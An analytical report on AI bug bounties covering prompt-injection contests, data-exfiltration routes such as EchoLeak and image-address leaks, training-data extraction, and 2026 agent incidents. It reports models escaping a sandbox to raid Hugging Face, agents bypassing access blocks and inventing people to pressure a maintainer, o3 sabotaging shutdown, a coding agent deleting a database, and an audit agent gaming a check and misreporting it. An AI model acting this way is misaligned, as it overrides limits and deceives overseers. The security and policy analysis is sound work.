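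The trials also need to use the same model. GPT-Red found a technique that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but according to Help Net Security it works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. If a researcher had reported that technique just before OpenAI changed models, a reviewer who tested it a week later might have rejected a valid report. OpenAI could keep a frozen copy of each model and test reports on the version in use when they arrived. It would also need copies of the web page, the agent's tools and its permission settings, since a change to any of them could alter the result. A second test on the current model would show whether the vulnerability still needs fixing, without affecting the reward.

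OpenAI already specifies model versions in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty*. It set a date after which only GPT-5.6 would be in scope and promised to tell researchers about later changes.

### Why an unreliable attack can still be worth paying for

The 50% rule saves reviewers a lot of work. An attack that meets it will usually succeed within a few attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, a reviewer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Without some threshold, anybody could claim to have found an attack that very rarely works, and the company would struggle to disprove it. OpenAI also told researchers in November that a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the flaw.

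An attacker often doesn't need a reliable attack. If 100,000 agents read a web page containing an attack that works 1% of the time, the attack will succeed about 1,000 times. An attack that works 60% of the time but reaches only 50 people will succeed about 30 times. Under OpenAI's rule, only the second attack qualifies for a reward. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about scale, noting that agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day.

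An attacker can also try the same person repeatedly. If an email has a 10% chance of hijacking an agent, seven such emails have about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. It is unclear whether OpenAI would count the seven emails as one attack that meets the 50% threshold or as seven separate attacks that fall short. A sensible reviewer would ask whether the victim would notice the repeated emails, which they might not if the agent reads and files the mail by itself.

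The threshold can also delay reports. A researcher who finds an attack that works 20% of the time has a reason to spend another week making it more effective before reporting it. During that week, the flaw remains open and the attack becomes more dangerous.

An alternative is to pay by expected harm, which is the number of agents that would encounter the attack, multiplied by its success rate and the average damage each time it works. If the web page that works 1% of the time cost each victim $20, the expected loss would be $20,000, compared with $6,000 for the 60% attack if it cost each victim $200.

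This is the right quantity, but a company would find it hard to measure. The attacker chooses how many agents to expose, and every researcher would claim that his page could attract many of them. Low success rates are also hard to estimate precisely. Five successes in 500 trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the calculated loss could vary sevenfold even if the damage were known.

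A rougher but workable version would keep the 50% rule for ordinary reports and add a separate route for attacks that succeed less often but can reach many people indiscriminately. A researcher using that route would submit the complete log of several hundred trials, and OpenAI would rerun them with a script. This is affordable because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file, so nobody needs to read the transcripts. OpenAI would have to allow automated testing on the researcher's own accounts and pay somewhat less, rather than nothing, for attacks with a low success rate.

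### 1.8 million attempts to break AI agents

Google worried that it might never run out of jailbreaks. Two large competitions provide evidence of whether the same is true of prompt injections.

Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for attacking and protecting AI systems, held the first competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes 44 invented workplaces, each with an agent, simulated tools, a rule for the agent to follow and a definition of what counted as breaking it. Entrants tried to make the agents break these rules, for example by leaking private information or making a forbidden purchase. They attacked through the chat window or through material the agent read. Gray Swan hid the names of the 22 models and released the tasks in four weekly waves. An automated judge marked the entries,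 and human experts from the government institutes heard appeals.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants got every model to break its rules on every kind of task it faced. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. Both rates are higher than the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded overall because a session can contain many attempts. Indirect injection, which had the clearer victims, was therefore also easier to carry out, at least in these simulations.

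Gray Swan divided a prize pool of $171,800 among 161 people. It awarded prizes for the most successful attacks and for being the first to break a particular model on a particular task. It also rewarded people who found models refusing harmless requests, which was sensible because a company can make any agent safe by having it refuse everything.

The pool works out at less than $3 per successful attack. At the average of $500 that OpenAI paid for its first safety reports, the same 62,000 successes would have cost $31 million. Unlike a standing offer to pay for each attack, a contest with a fixed pool can accept an unlimited number of them.

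Contests can also serve purposes besides finding flaws. Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject, a contest on indirect injection, partly to teach people about the problem in a safe but realistic setting, according to its *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). One prizewinner, who trains language models for a living, said the contest had made him rethink the importance of their safety.

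### Better defences and automated attackers

Dziemian and colleagues studied Gray Swan's next large competition, which lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. Entrants could use only indirect injection, and most had to hide the attack as well as carry it out. In one scenario, a user asks an agent for a summary of urgent emails. A successful attack makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees a normal answer and misses the deadline.

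The 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker could expect, because entrants could read the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, whereas the curve should have flattened if people had been using up a limited supply of attacks. CAISI, which helped analyse the results, refers in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* to the "enormous space" of possible attacks written in ordinary language. But people reusing a few good ideas could also produce a steady rise, so the curve is better evidence that the supply of prompts is endless than that the supply of flaws is.

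Since then the leading models have become much harder for people to hijack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from Gray Swan's competitions now work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude ones. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's own tests, published in December 2026, found Google's Gemini 4 Argon the hardest to compromise. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that anyone can download.

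Automated attackers have improved too. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the second competition, compared with 13% for human testers. The target was GPT-5.1, which was no longer OpenAI's best model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in training and credits it with making GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model at that point, though about 3.8% of what OpenAI calls stronger injections still got through.

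Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, set groups of AI agents to search for injections and share notes. The agents broke models that had resisted the human attacks, and agents that used more capable models did better. The researchers switched off the protections that Google places around Gemini, so the experiment measures the weakness of the models themselves and doesn't show how often anyone could hijack a finished product.

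All this weakens the case for paying outsiders to find new wordings. A company with an automated attacker can generate wordings continuously and train on them without paying outsiders for each one. Outsiders probably add more when they attack a finished product, where they might find that a particular connector passes on text the agent should never see, or that a permission lasts longer than the user expects. Gray Swan's newer contests have moved in that direction. Its *Latest News* lists a $300,000 challenge announced on 20 October 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes what is probably the same contest, a three-week public bug bounty for indirect injections against production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in real products.

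### What counts as the same injection

Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each attack's text, separately for each model and scenario. This catches only exact copies, because moving one comma changes the fingerprint, so they also grouped the successful attacks by similarity of meaning. The largest group contained 63 slightly different entries, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

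A company would owe that participant 63 rewards for one idea if it paid for each prompt, but only one if it paid for each idea, even though the attack worked on email assistants, coding agents and other products that may need separate repairs.

Under its security bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a flaw and gives a single reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause. This is reasonable for ordinary software, but somebody could argue that all prompt injections have the same underlying cause, which is that language models don't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. On that view, Anthropic would pay the first person to report an injection and treat every later report as a duplicate.

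The calendar attack on Gemini suggests a narrower definition of a duplicate, which would work better. Two reports could count as duplicates if the attacker's text enters by the same route and causes the same kind of action, whatever the wording. An attack that reached the same tool through a shared document instead of the calendar would count as a separate flaw. If an agent reads six kinds of outside material and can take five sensitive actions, there are at most 30 payable combinations, which a company can budget for. After announcing a fix, the company could pay again for an attack that gets past it, so that researchers have a reason to test whether the fix worked.

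Anthropic's rules for Claude Code, its coding agent, show what can go wrong with a broad definition. Claude Code asks the user's permission before it runs certain commands. The rules warn that Anthropic is working on a general fix for ways around this permission prompt, and that it will probably close reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. The warning is honest, and Anthropic shouldn't have to pay repeatedly for reports of a problem it is already fixing. But researchers can't see the unfinished fix, so they can't tell whether it would stop their attacks. A researcher may therefore decide not to report an attack that the fix would miss, even though Anthropic needs to know about it.

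An attack can also work on several companies' models. When Dziemian and colleagues retested attacks, the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the retested attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats a well-defended model is therefore a more useful warning to other companies, and it seems fair for each company that has to fix its model to reward the researcher.

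### Paying for the hijack or for the damage

OpenAI will pay for an injection only if it makes the agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Google also bases its rewards mainly on the result. Anthropic's rules don't mention prompt injection by name, but they cover flaws in the company's code and infrastructure and exclude problems with what its models write. Anthropic would presumably pay for hidden text that makes Claude Code run a command without asking permission, subject to the warning about duplicates, but not for hidden text that makes Claude insult someone.

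A hijack that uses permission the user has already given falls between those two cases. Claude Code has a mode in which it edits files in the current folder without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible for this. That is fair if Claude makes a careless edit, but much less fair if a stranger's text caused the edit, because the user gave permission to Claude and not to the stranger. Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence about indirect injection to its rules.

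There is a good argument for paying for the hijack itself, whatever it leads to. The underlying flaw is that the model follows injected instructions, and that flaw can remain when the agent's tools change. An injection that can only make an agent answer in rhyme today could make it spend the user's money once the company adds a payment tool. Kurakin and colleagues tested for this flaw by trying to make agents take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. They reasoned that a model may refuse a harmful instruction because it detects the harm, but still follow other injected instructions. They also point out that several harmless-looking actions can add up to a harmful one.

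However, the competitions suggest that a company would receive thousands of reports if it paid researchers just for getting a model to follow injected instructions, and automated attackers can already supply the same information. The company could instead study this behaviour with its own tests and occasional contests, and keep its standing bounty for attacks that reach something valuable.

Paying for harmful consequences tempts researchers to cause them. Programmes can avoid this by accepting a harmless demonstration that uses the same capability. For example, a researcher who claims that an attack could steal a victim's mail can make the agent forward one blank message between two of her own accounts. The reviewer can then see that a stranger's text controls the forwarding tool, and set the reward according to what the tool could have sent. The same method should apply to the email summary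 that left out a deadline. Marking one message as read looks trivial in a log, but it proves that an outsider can control which emails a user hears about.

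## Data leakage: private chats, company secrets and memorised text

In October 2026 the security company Parameter Labs found a way to read other people's private ChatGPT conversations. The attacker only had to get a signed-in user to open a link to a shared chat. OpenAI paid a $5,000 bounty. Willison (2026), who summarised the researchers' post *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* on his blog, thought this "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw.

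The attack exploited a flaw in the code of ChatGPT's web page and did not involve fooling the language model. ChatGPT can display a small web page inside a conversation. Because anyone may have written that page, ChatGPT keeps it in a sandbox, a sealed frame with no access to the rest of the site. To draw mathematical graphs, ChatGPT used a free code library called MathLive, which includes an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas. The keyboard accepted messages from any frame, even a sealed one, and inserted any web code they contained into ChatGPT's own page. The researchers' page could therefore send the keyboard a message that opened a second frame outside the sandbox.

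As another defence, ChatGPT ran scripts only from a short list of websites. YouTube was on the list, and the researchers found a YouTube service that would return their own script in a form the browser ran. Their code could then do almost anything the victim could. It could fetch private chats and send them to an outside server by writing them into the address of an image.

The researchers reported the flaw on 18 October, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026). OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1 three days later, and blocked the attack on the web version by 26 October. Parameter had tested it only between its own accounts and found no sign that anyone had used it on real people. MathLive then changed its keyboard to accept messages only from its own site unless a developer decides otherwise.

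Bounties are well suited to flaws like this one, which was serious, easy to check and fixed within eight days. It also depended on how software from three organisations fitted together, which an outsider may be more likely to examine than the staff of any one of them.

### The price of a private conversation

Meta had paid more for a comparable flaw. Sandeep Hodkasia received $10,000 for showing that anyone could read other people's private prompts to Meta's chatbot and its answers, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025). Parameter's attack needed each victim to open a link, which might justify a lower payment, but it also let the attacker act in the victim's account. OpenAI paid nothing for the flaws that exposed chat histories in March 2023, described in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Patches Account Takeover Vulnerabilities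 in ChatGPT*, because it did not yet have a bounty programme.

OpenAI announced its higher security rewards on 2 November 2026, five days after Parameter published its findings. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, as Help Net Security reported. OpenAI gave two worked examples:

| OpenAI's example | Reward before | Maximum base reward now | Total with bonuses |
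|---|---|---|---|
| One-click takeover of a ChatGPT account | $6,500 | $30,000 | $51,577 |
| Exceptional flaw | Up to $100,000 | $100,000 | $171,925 |

These are illustrations, and Clubic notes that OpenAI has not paid anyone the larger sum. To reach it, a researcher would have to find an exceptional flaw in a recently launched feature, which multiplies the base reward by 1.30. A high-quality report multiplies it by another 1.15. Punto Informatico gives those two factors and the total, which implies that the highest of the five loyalty tiers adds a further 1.15:

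$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Applying the same three factors to $30,000 gives the other total.

OpenAI's maximum base reward is $30,000 for a critical flaw and $100,000 for an exceptional one, so the classification matters more than all the bonuses together, which add at most 72%. Punto Informatico's example of an exceptional flaw is one that exposes users' messages, and Parameter found a flaw of this kind.

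Parameter may get more money. OpenAI promised to top up any bounty it had awarded in the 30 days before the announcement if it would have paid more under the new ranges. Parameter reported the flaw it found 15 days before the announcement, so its award falls within that period. If OpenAI considers the flaw worth the full $30,000, it owes the researchers another $25,000 before any loyalty bonus. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it has paid this.

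### EchoLeak, and the ways data gets out

A leak can also start with injected text, as it did with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions by searching the user's email, files and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft in early 2025 and published it that June.

The attacker emailed the victim instructions worded as if for a person, which got them past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections. When the victim later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with other search results and followed the instructions. It put sensitive information from those results into the address of an image. The victim's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the victim having to click on anything.

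The attack could have exposed whatever Copilot had retrieved for that conversation, including emails, documents and Teams messages. Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 9.3, and fixed it on its own servers. The company said it had affected no customers. Outsiders can't check this because only Microsoft has the logs, but nobody has publicly identified a victim.

EchoLeak and Parameter's attack began differently, but both got the data out through an image address. So did an attack on GitLab's chatbot, Duo, that Omer Mayraz reported in 2025. He hid instructions in a public project, and Duo copied code from a private project into an image address. Willison writes that GitLab's fix limited links and images to trusted addresses.

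It is easier to set bounties for leaks than for prompt injections in general, because an attacker can word the hidden text in endless ways, but data can leave a product in far fewer, and engineers can close each one. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* describes a less obvious route, in the part of ChatGPT that runs code, which users had reason to think was sealed off. The same company later found that two supposedly isolated ChatGPT accounts could exchange information through an internal service for software packages, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*. A company could reasonably pay for each new route and treat reports that reuse a known one as duplicates.

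An earlier case suggests that showing how data can be stolen also affects how seriously a company takes a report. In 2024 Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a malicious link could plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI initially labelled this a safety issue rather than a security one, according to BGR's *ChatGPT memory exploit left your private chat data exposed*. Rehberger then showed that the planted instructions could send all of a victim's later chats to his server. OpenAI closed that route, though attackers could still try to plant false memories.

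### Four kinds of leak

People use the word "leak" for losses that harm very different groups:

| What leaks | Who is harmed | Which programmes pay |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's chats or files | That user, and anyone the files mention | OpenAI and Meta have paid; Google offers up to $15,000 |
| Memorised training text | People whose details it contains; authors | Google's 2023 rules covered private text |
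| Model weights or hidden reasoning | Mainly the company, though sometimes users or the public | Google offers up to $5,000 for stolen models; OpenAI pays for exposed reasoning |
| System prompts | Usually nobody | Google's 2023 rules covered only those containing sensitive information |

The first row is the clearest case for paying, but a bounty covers only leaks that the company accepts as flaws. Meta paid Hodkasia for a flaw that could have exposed private chats. The Meta AI app also had a public feed of "shared" conversations, and many people whose chats appeared there had not realised that others could see them, but Meta insisted that this was not a bug.

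Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies all of them can run the model without the company's safety classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The public therefore has a stake in keeping weights secret, even though they are company property. Google's limit of $5,000 for model theft looks low beside the $35,000 that Anthropic pays for one universal jailbreak, but copying a whole model would probably mean breaking into Google's servers, and Google's panel could then use its reward table for security bugs instead.

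Attackers can also steal a small part of a model by asking it questions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20, though one layer isn't enough to run a model. They had OpenAI's approval and deleted the data after the company confirmed the result. Such a report is simple to verify because the company can compare the recovered layer with its own copy.

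OpenAI pays for reports of model outputs that reveal proprietary information about hidden reasoning, the text that many models produce while working towards an answer. One objection is that these payments protect OpenAI more than the public. Competitors could use the reasoning to train cheaper models, and in 2024 OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it. OpenAI's safety and security staff also have to assess these reports alongside reports of harm to users.

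OpenAI also hid its models' reasoning for safety. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and believed this would work better if it did not train the model to make its reasoning presentable to users. This benefits the public, though indirectly. But outsiders could also learn from the hidden text. A researcher who found a model planning to deceive its user might be paid for exposing the reasoning, even though the plan was the more important discovery.

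Hidden reasoning can contain users' secrets too. In August 2026 researchers found a flaw in the services that give developers access to OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models. These services encrypt the reasoning before sending it to developers. The researchers could recover it, including passwords and access keys, by passing encrypted blocks from publicly posted logs to weaker models, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026). A flaw like this deserves a much larger reward than a trick that makes a model describe how it solved a sum. OpenAI could pay for the first from its safety budget and treat the second as a matter of protecting trade secrets.

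System prompts, the hidden setup texts that come before a conversation, deserve a bounty the least of the four. Anthropic's view that exposing them is no security risk is sensible, because a product that becomes unsafe when someone reads its instructions is badly designed. Tenable's *HackedGPT* explains that researchers often extract ChatGPT's system prompt and can learn from it which tools the model has. This may help an attacker, but it also helps people looking for flaws to report.

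Tenable also notes that ChatGPT adds the user's stored memories to the system prompt. Extracting the prompt from your own account reveals only your own memories, which harms nobody, but extracting it from someone else's would expose private data. Google's old rule handled this well because it was based on whether the text contained anything sensitive.

Anthropic's policy on system prompts and OpenAI's policy on reasoning don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention system prompts, although its clause on other proprietary information might cover them.

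### Telling a real leak from an invention

Researchers can prove a leak between users most clearly by planting data. A researcher creates two accounts, puts a string of 20 random letters in a private chat on one, and tries to read it from the other. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, too many for a model to produce the right one by guessing.

Planted secrets also work in open contests. Willison (2026) describes one in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret he had given it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded. Irarrázaval could have confirmed a successful attempt immediately, and the contest put nobody's real data at risk.

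Some leaks happen by accident. In *URGENT*, a report on the Bugcrowd platform, Uzonyi (2026) recounts how ChatGPT showed him what looked like a stranger's medical records while he was using it normally. He filed it as prompt injection, although he hadn't injected anything. The first reviewer closed his report as "not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. OpenAI later reopened it after a wider internal review found a real technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It rated the report P1 and paid him $2,000.

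Uzonyi writes in his summary that OpenAI confirmed the records were real, but a later passage in the same document says OpenAI did not. OpenAI confirmed only that the flaw existed. It has not been publicly proven that a real patient's records appeared on his screen.

His main complaint is that a language model can invent a convincing medical record, so a reviewer may mistake a real breach for an invention. He wants someone with access to the company's logs to check such reports before anyone closes them, especially those with detailed, consistent personal data.

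Even a detailed response can be invented, though. In May 2025 another researcher told OpenAI that its transcription model was giving him other people's chats. One response contained a long financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan, which he thought no model could have made up. OpenAI explained that a bug had cut his long recording down to an empty request, and that the model had generated text from a random starting point. He then noticed that most of the figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public records, and he apologised for raising a public alarm.

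Under Uzonyi's rule, an engineer would have checked the logs for this false alarm too, but that seems acceptable. The engineer can search the logs automatically for a distinctive phrase and learn whether it came from another account, without reading anyone's conversations. Running the prompt again can't settle the question, because a leak that depends on unusual conditions may not recur.

### Matching memorised text to its source

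Apparent training data raises the same doubt, but the place to look for a match is the training text.

Nasr and colleagues showed how to extract memorised text from ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After many repetitions it sometimes produced other text instead, including a real person's email signature with contact details. To find out how much of this output came from training data, the researchers compared it with about ten terabytes of text from public datasets. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched, since a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

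"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports extracting more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of queries. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, about 86% contained real ones. A reviewer who assumed the details were always real would therefore have been wrong about roughly one in seven of these outputs.

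The method can prove that a passage was memorised, but it can't rule memorisation out. When Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for a sample of the outputs, they found roughly twice as many matches as in their own collection. More seriously, the method works best on text that is already public. If a model repeated a private email, there might be no public copy to match it against. Outsiders are therefore least able to verify the most harmful leaks, and must rely on the company to search its own training data.

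Newer work has extracted much longer passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues gave models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue it. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 about 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped at around 4%. These models are no longer the latest, so the figures don't show what their successors would do.

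Anyone can verify such a finding by comparing the output with the printed book. But a bounty probably shouldn't pay for it. The harm is to the author or publisher, who can sue. Under its 2023 rules, Google asked for private text, and a bestselling novel isn't private. A company that paid for each extracted book would also be paying for evidence that plaintiffs could use in their lawsuits against it.

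Leaks of memorised text are harder to fix than leaks between users. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the memorised text would still be in the model, and another prompt might bring it out. The company can filter outputs that match its training data, and it can reduce memorisation in its next model by removing repeated passages before training.

### Proof without victims

Nasr and colleagues had to extract real people's contact details to show that ChatGPT would reveal them. Their paper hid those details, and their warning to OpenAI was valuable, but a bounty that paid for each record would encourage strangers to amass people's contact details.

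Companies could plant invented records in their training data and pay anyone who extracted one. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) used planted secrets to measure memorisation. A planted record would be a better basis for a reward than a stranger's phone number, because it would give the researcher clear proof without exposing any real person's data. The test would have limits, since models mostly memorise text they see many times, and a planted record would be useless as a marker once somebody published it.

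Researchers who hack into accounts face a similar temptation to go too far. In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron broke into OpenAI's help forum, where people sign in with their ChatGPT accounts. They used a second flaw to take over the accounts of several OpenAI employees. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) explains that they wanted to prove how far the access went without learning anything sensitive. They used an employee's Codex account to submit a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, then stopped testing. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

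The harmless change was good proof, but the researchers had entered real people's accounts to make it. One researcher, Mohan Pedhapati, said they could have read everything those people discussed with ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. OpenAI's rules required researchers to use their own accounts and excluded the forum, which another company hosts. OpenAI said its reward covered only the flaw on its own side.

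With two accounts of their own, the researchers could have proved that an attacker could take over a ChatGPT account, but not that the attack reached OpenAI's code, which made the flaw far more serious. OpenAI could let researchers prove this without anyone opening an employee's chats by creating a dummy employee account with access to a file containing a planted phrase. A researcher who sent in the phrase would have proved the full reach of the attack, and OpenAI could pay on that basis.

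## Harmful actions that no attacker caused: the agent incidents of 2026

One clause of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty could cover harm that an agent does without an attacker. It applies when an OpenAI agent "performs some potentially harmful action" that the rules don't list elsewhere, and unlike the clause on hijacking, it doesn't mention an attacker. Reports under it must indicate "plausible and material harm". Google's nearest category, rogue actions, covers only attacks.

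OpenAI's announcement doesn't define "plausible" or "material". IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes one of OpenAI's own cases that shows why the definitions matter. A user asked an unreleased model for a list of large lakes, with a source from the web. The agent worked out the answer with code, then uploaded the file to the internet without asking so that it could cite it. Publishing a list of lakes is harmless, but doing the same with a client's accounts would be serious. The lake case might qualify if "plausible" harm includes what the agent could easily have done with a different file.

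The clause sets no minimum success rate, but it covers only agents that are OpenAI products, so it would have excluded the three incidents that caused the most alarm in the summer of 2026.

### Three incidents outside any bounty

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the test from its production database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it before OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its own security staff had also noticed unusual activity.

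The models were a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused less often than usual and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. No outsider could use the prototype or watch the test, so no bounty rule could have applied to the agents' behaviour. Somebody might have earned an ordinary reward for reporting one of the software flaws the agents exploited, but the report would have revealed nothing about the agents.

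On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when an Australian portal for Medicare statistics blocked its access to some information. The agent bypassed the block and read non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

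The Australian government's systems did not detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found it by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of billions of test and training runs. The agent wasn't a public product, and nobody outside the company knew there was a breach to report.

The UK's AISI discovered the third case in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI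 has found no resulting harm.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Customers could not buy the models in that form, so a bounty limited to products would not have applied. AISI was also a trusted testing partner, so it could tell the developers directly without a bounty.

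Outsiders did notice something in two of the three cases. Hugging Face's staff saw an intruder, and the maintainer saw suspicious code. But neither had access to the agent's instructions or the logs of what it had done before it reached them. A programme that asks researchers to reproduce a problem from their own accounts offers little to people in that position.

### A database deleted by a product on sale

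A bounty is much better suited to what happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application when it deleted the database, although he had told it to make no changes. He posted screenshots on X. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

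The user found this failure in a public product and could show what he had asked for. The company could also make a specific repair, whatever had caused the model to issue the command. If an OpenAI agent had done the same thing, the user would have had a good case for reporting it as "plausible and material harm".

An earlier accident of this kind happened in 2024. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes the user hadn't intended and left the machine unusable.

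### Proving that nobody asked for it

A reviewer checking a hijacking can look for the attacker's text. To confirm that an agent acted unprompted, the reviewer has to establish that no such text exists and that the user didn't ask for the result.

The user's last message isn't enough to establish what the agent was told to do, because an earlier conversation or a settings file may contain a standing instruction. The user may also have approved the action without reading the agent's request properly. A vague instruction such as "clean up this folder" could reasonably include deleting some of its contents. A harmful reading of a vague instruction may still be a fault, but it is a different fault from ignoring a clear order to leave the files alone.

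Investigators can settle much of this with logs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommended keeping records of certain agent inputs and outputs, partly so that investigators could link an agent's behaviour to particular choices by its user. Ezell and colleagues also want information about the tools and the rest of the system, because the model may not be at fault. For example, a coding agent may leave a bug in place because the software around the model didn't pass it every error message.

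The model's reasoning may help explain an action, but users often can't see that reasoning. A company that keeps the reasoning can examine it without publishing it. The company should be more cautious about an agent's own account of what happened, because that account may leave out the action.

The next step is to run the task again from the same starting state. An engineer can do this for a folder of files by restoring a copy before each run, but it may be impossible for an agent on the open internet. In AISI's tests, one agent left messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them. Resetting AISI's computers would not have removed those messages and accounts. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but those runs weren't independent.

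A failure can also be real but rare. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. At that rate, ten reruns would show no sabotage about half the time, so a few harmless reruns can't prove that a user invented the problem.

### What Palisade learned from paying for misbehaviour

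Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, ran a bounty for unprompted misbehaviour from 5 August to 9 September 2025. Turtayev and colleagues report that it received 295 submissions and paid for nine. The prizes ranged from $250 to $1,000 and totalled $3,750.

Each entrant submitted a prompt and a sealed copy of the files and software that the agent would use. Palisade ran an agent based on o3 in that copy, had a language model examine the logs, and then had people review every entry. The sealed copy made entries easy to replay, at least for tasks that didn't depend on the outside world.

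One winning entry asked an agent to audit a list of transactions and get the report through an automatic check. The check failed the report because it flagged too few anomalies. The agent lowered the threshold for a suspicious payment from 10,000 to 1,000, then changed the report's total from 0 to 5 by hand. In later questioning it gave an account of the audit that omitted both changes. (By then the report did list five transactions, and a bug had kept the total at zero. The lower threshold was the more serious change.)

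Palisade's rules required misbehaviour to arise "without contrived prompts or deliberate abuse". Nobody told the agent to change the threshold, but the entrant had built a check that required more anomalies. It is debatable whether that counts as contrived, since real companies also set staff foolish targets. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that entrants could refine their cases until they met the criteria, which differs from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use. Palisade did not test variations of the prompts.

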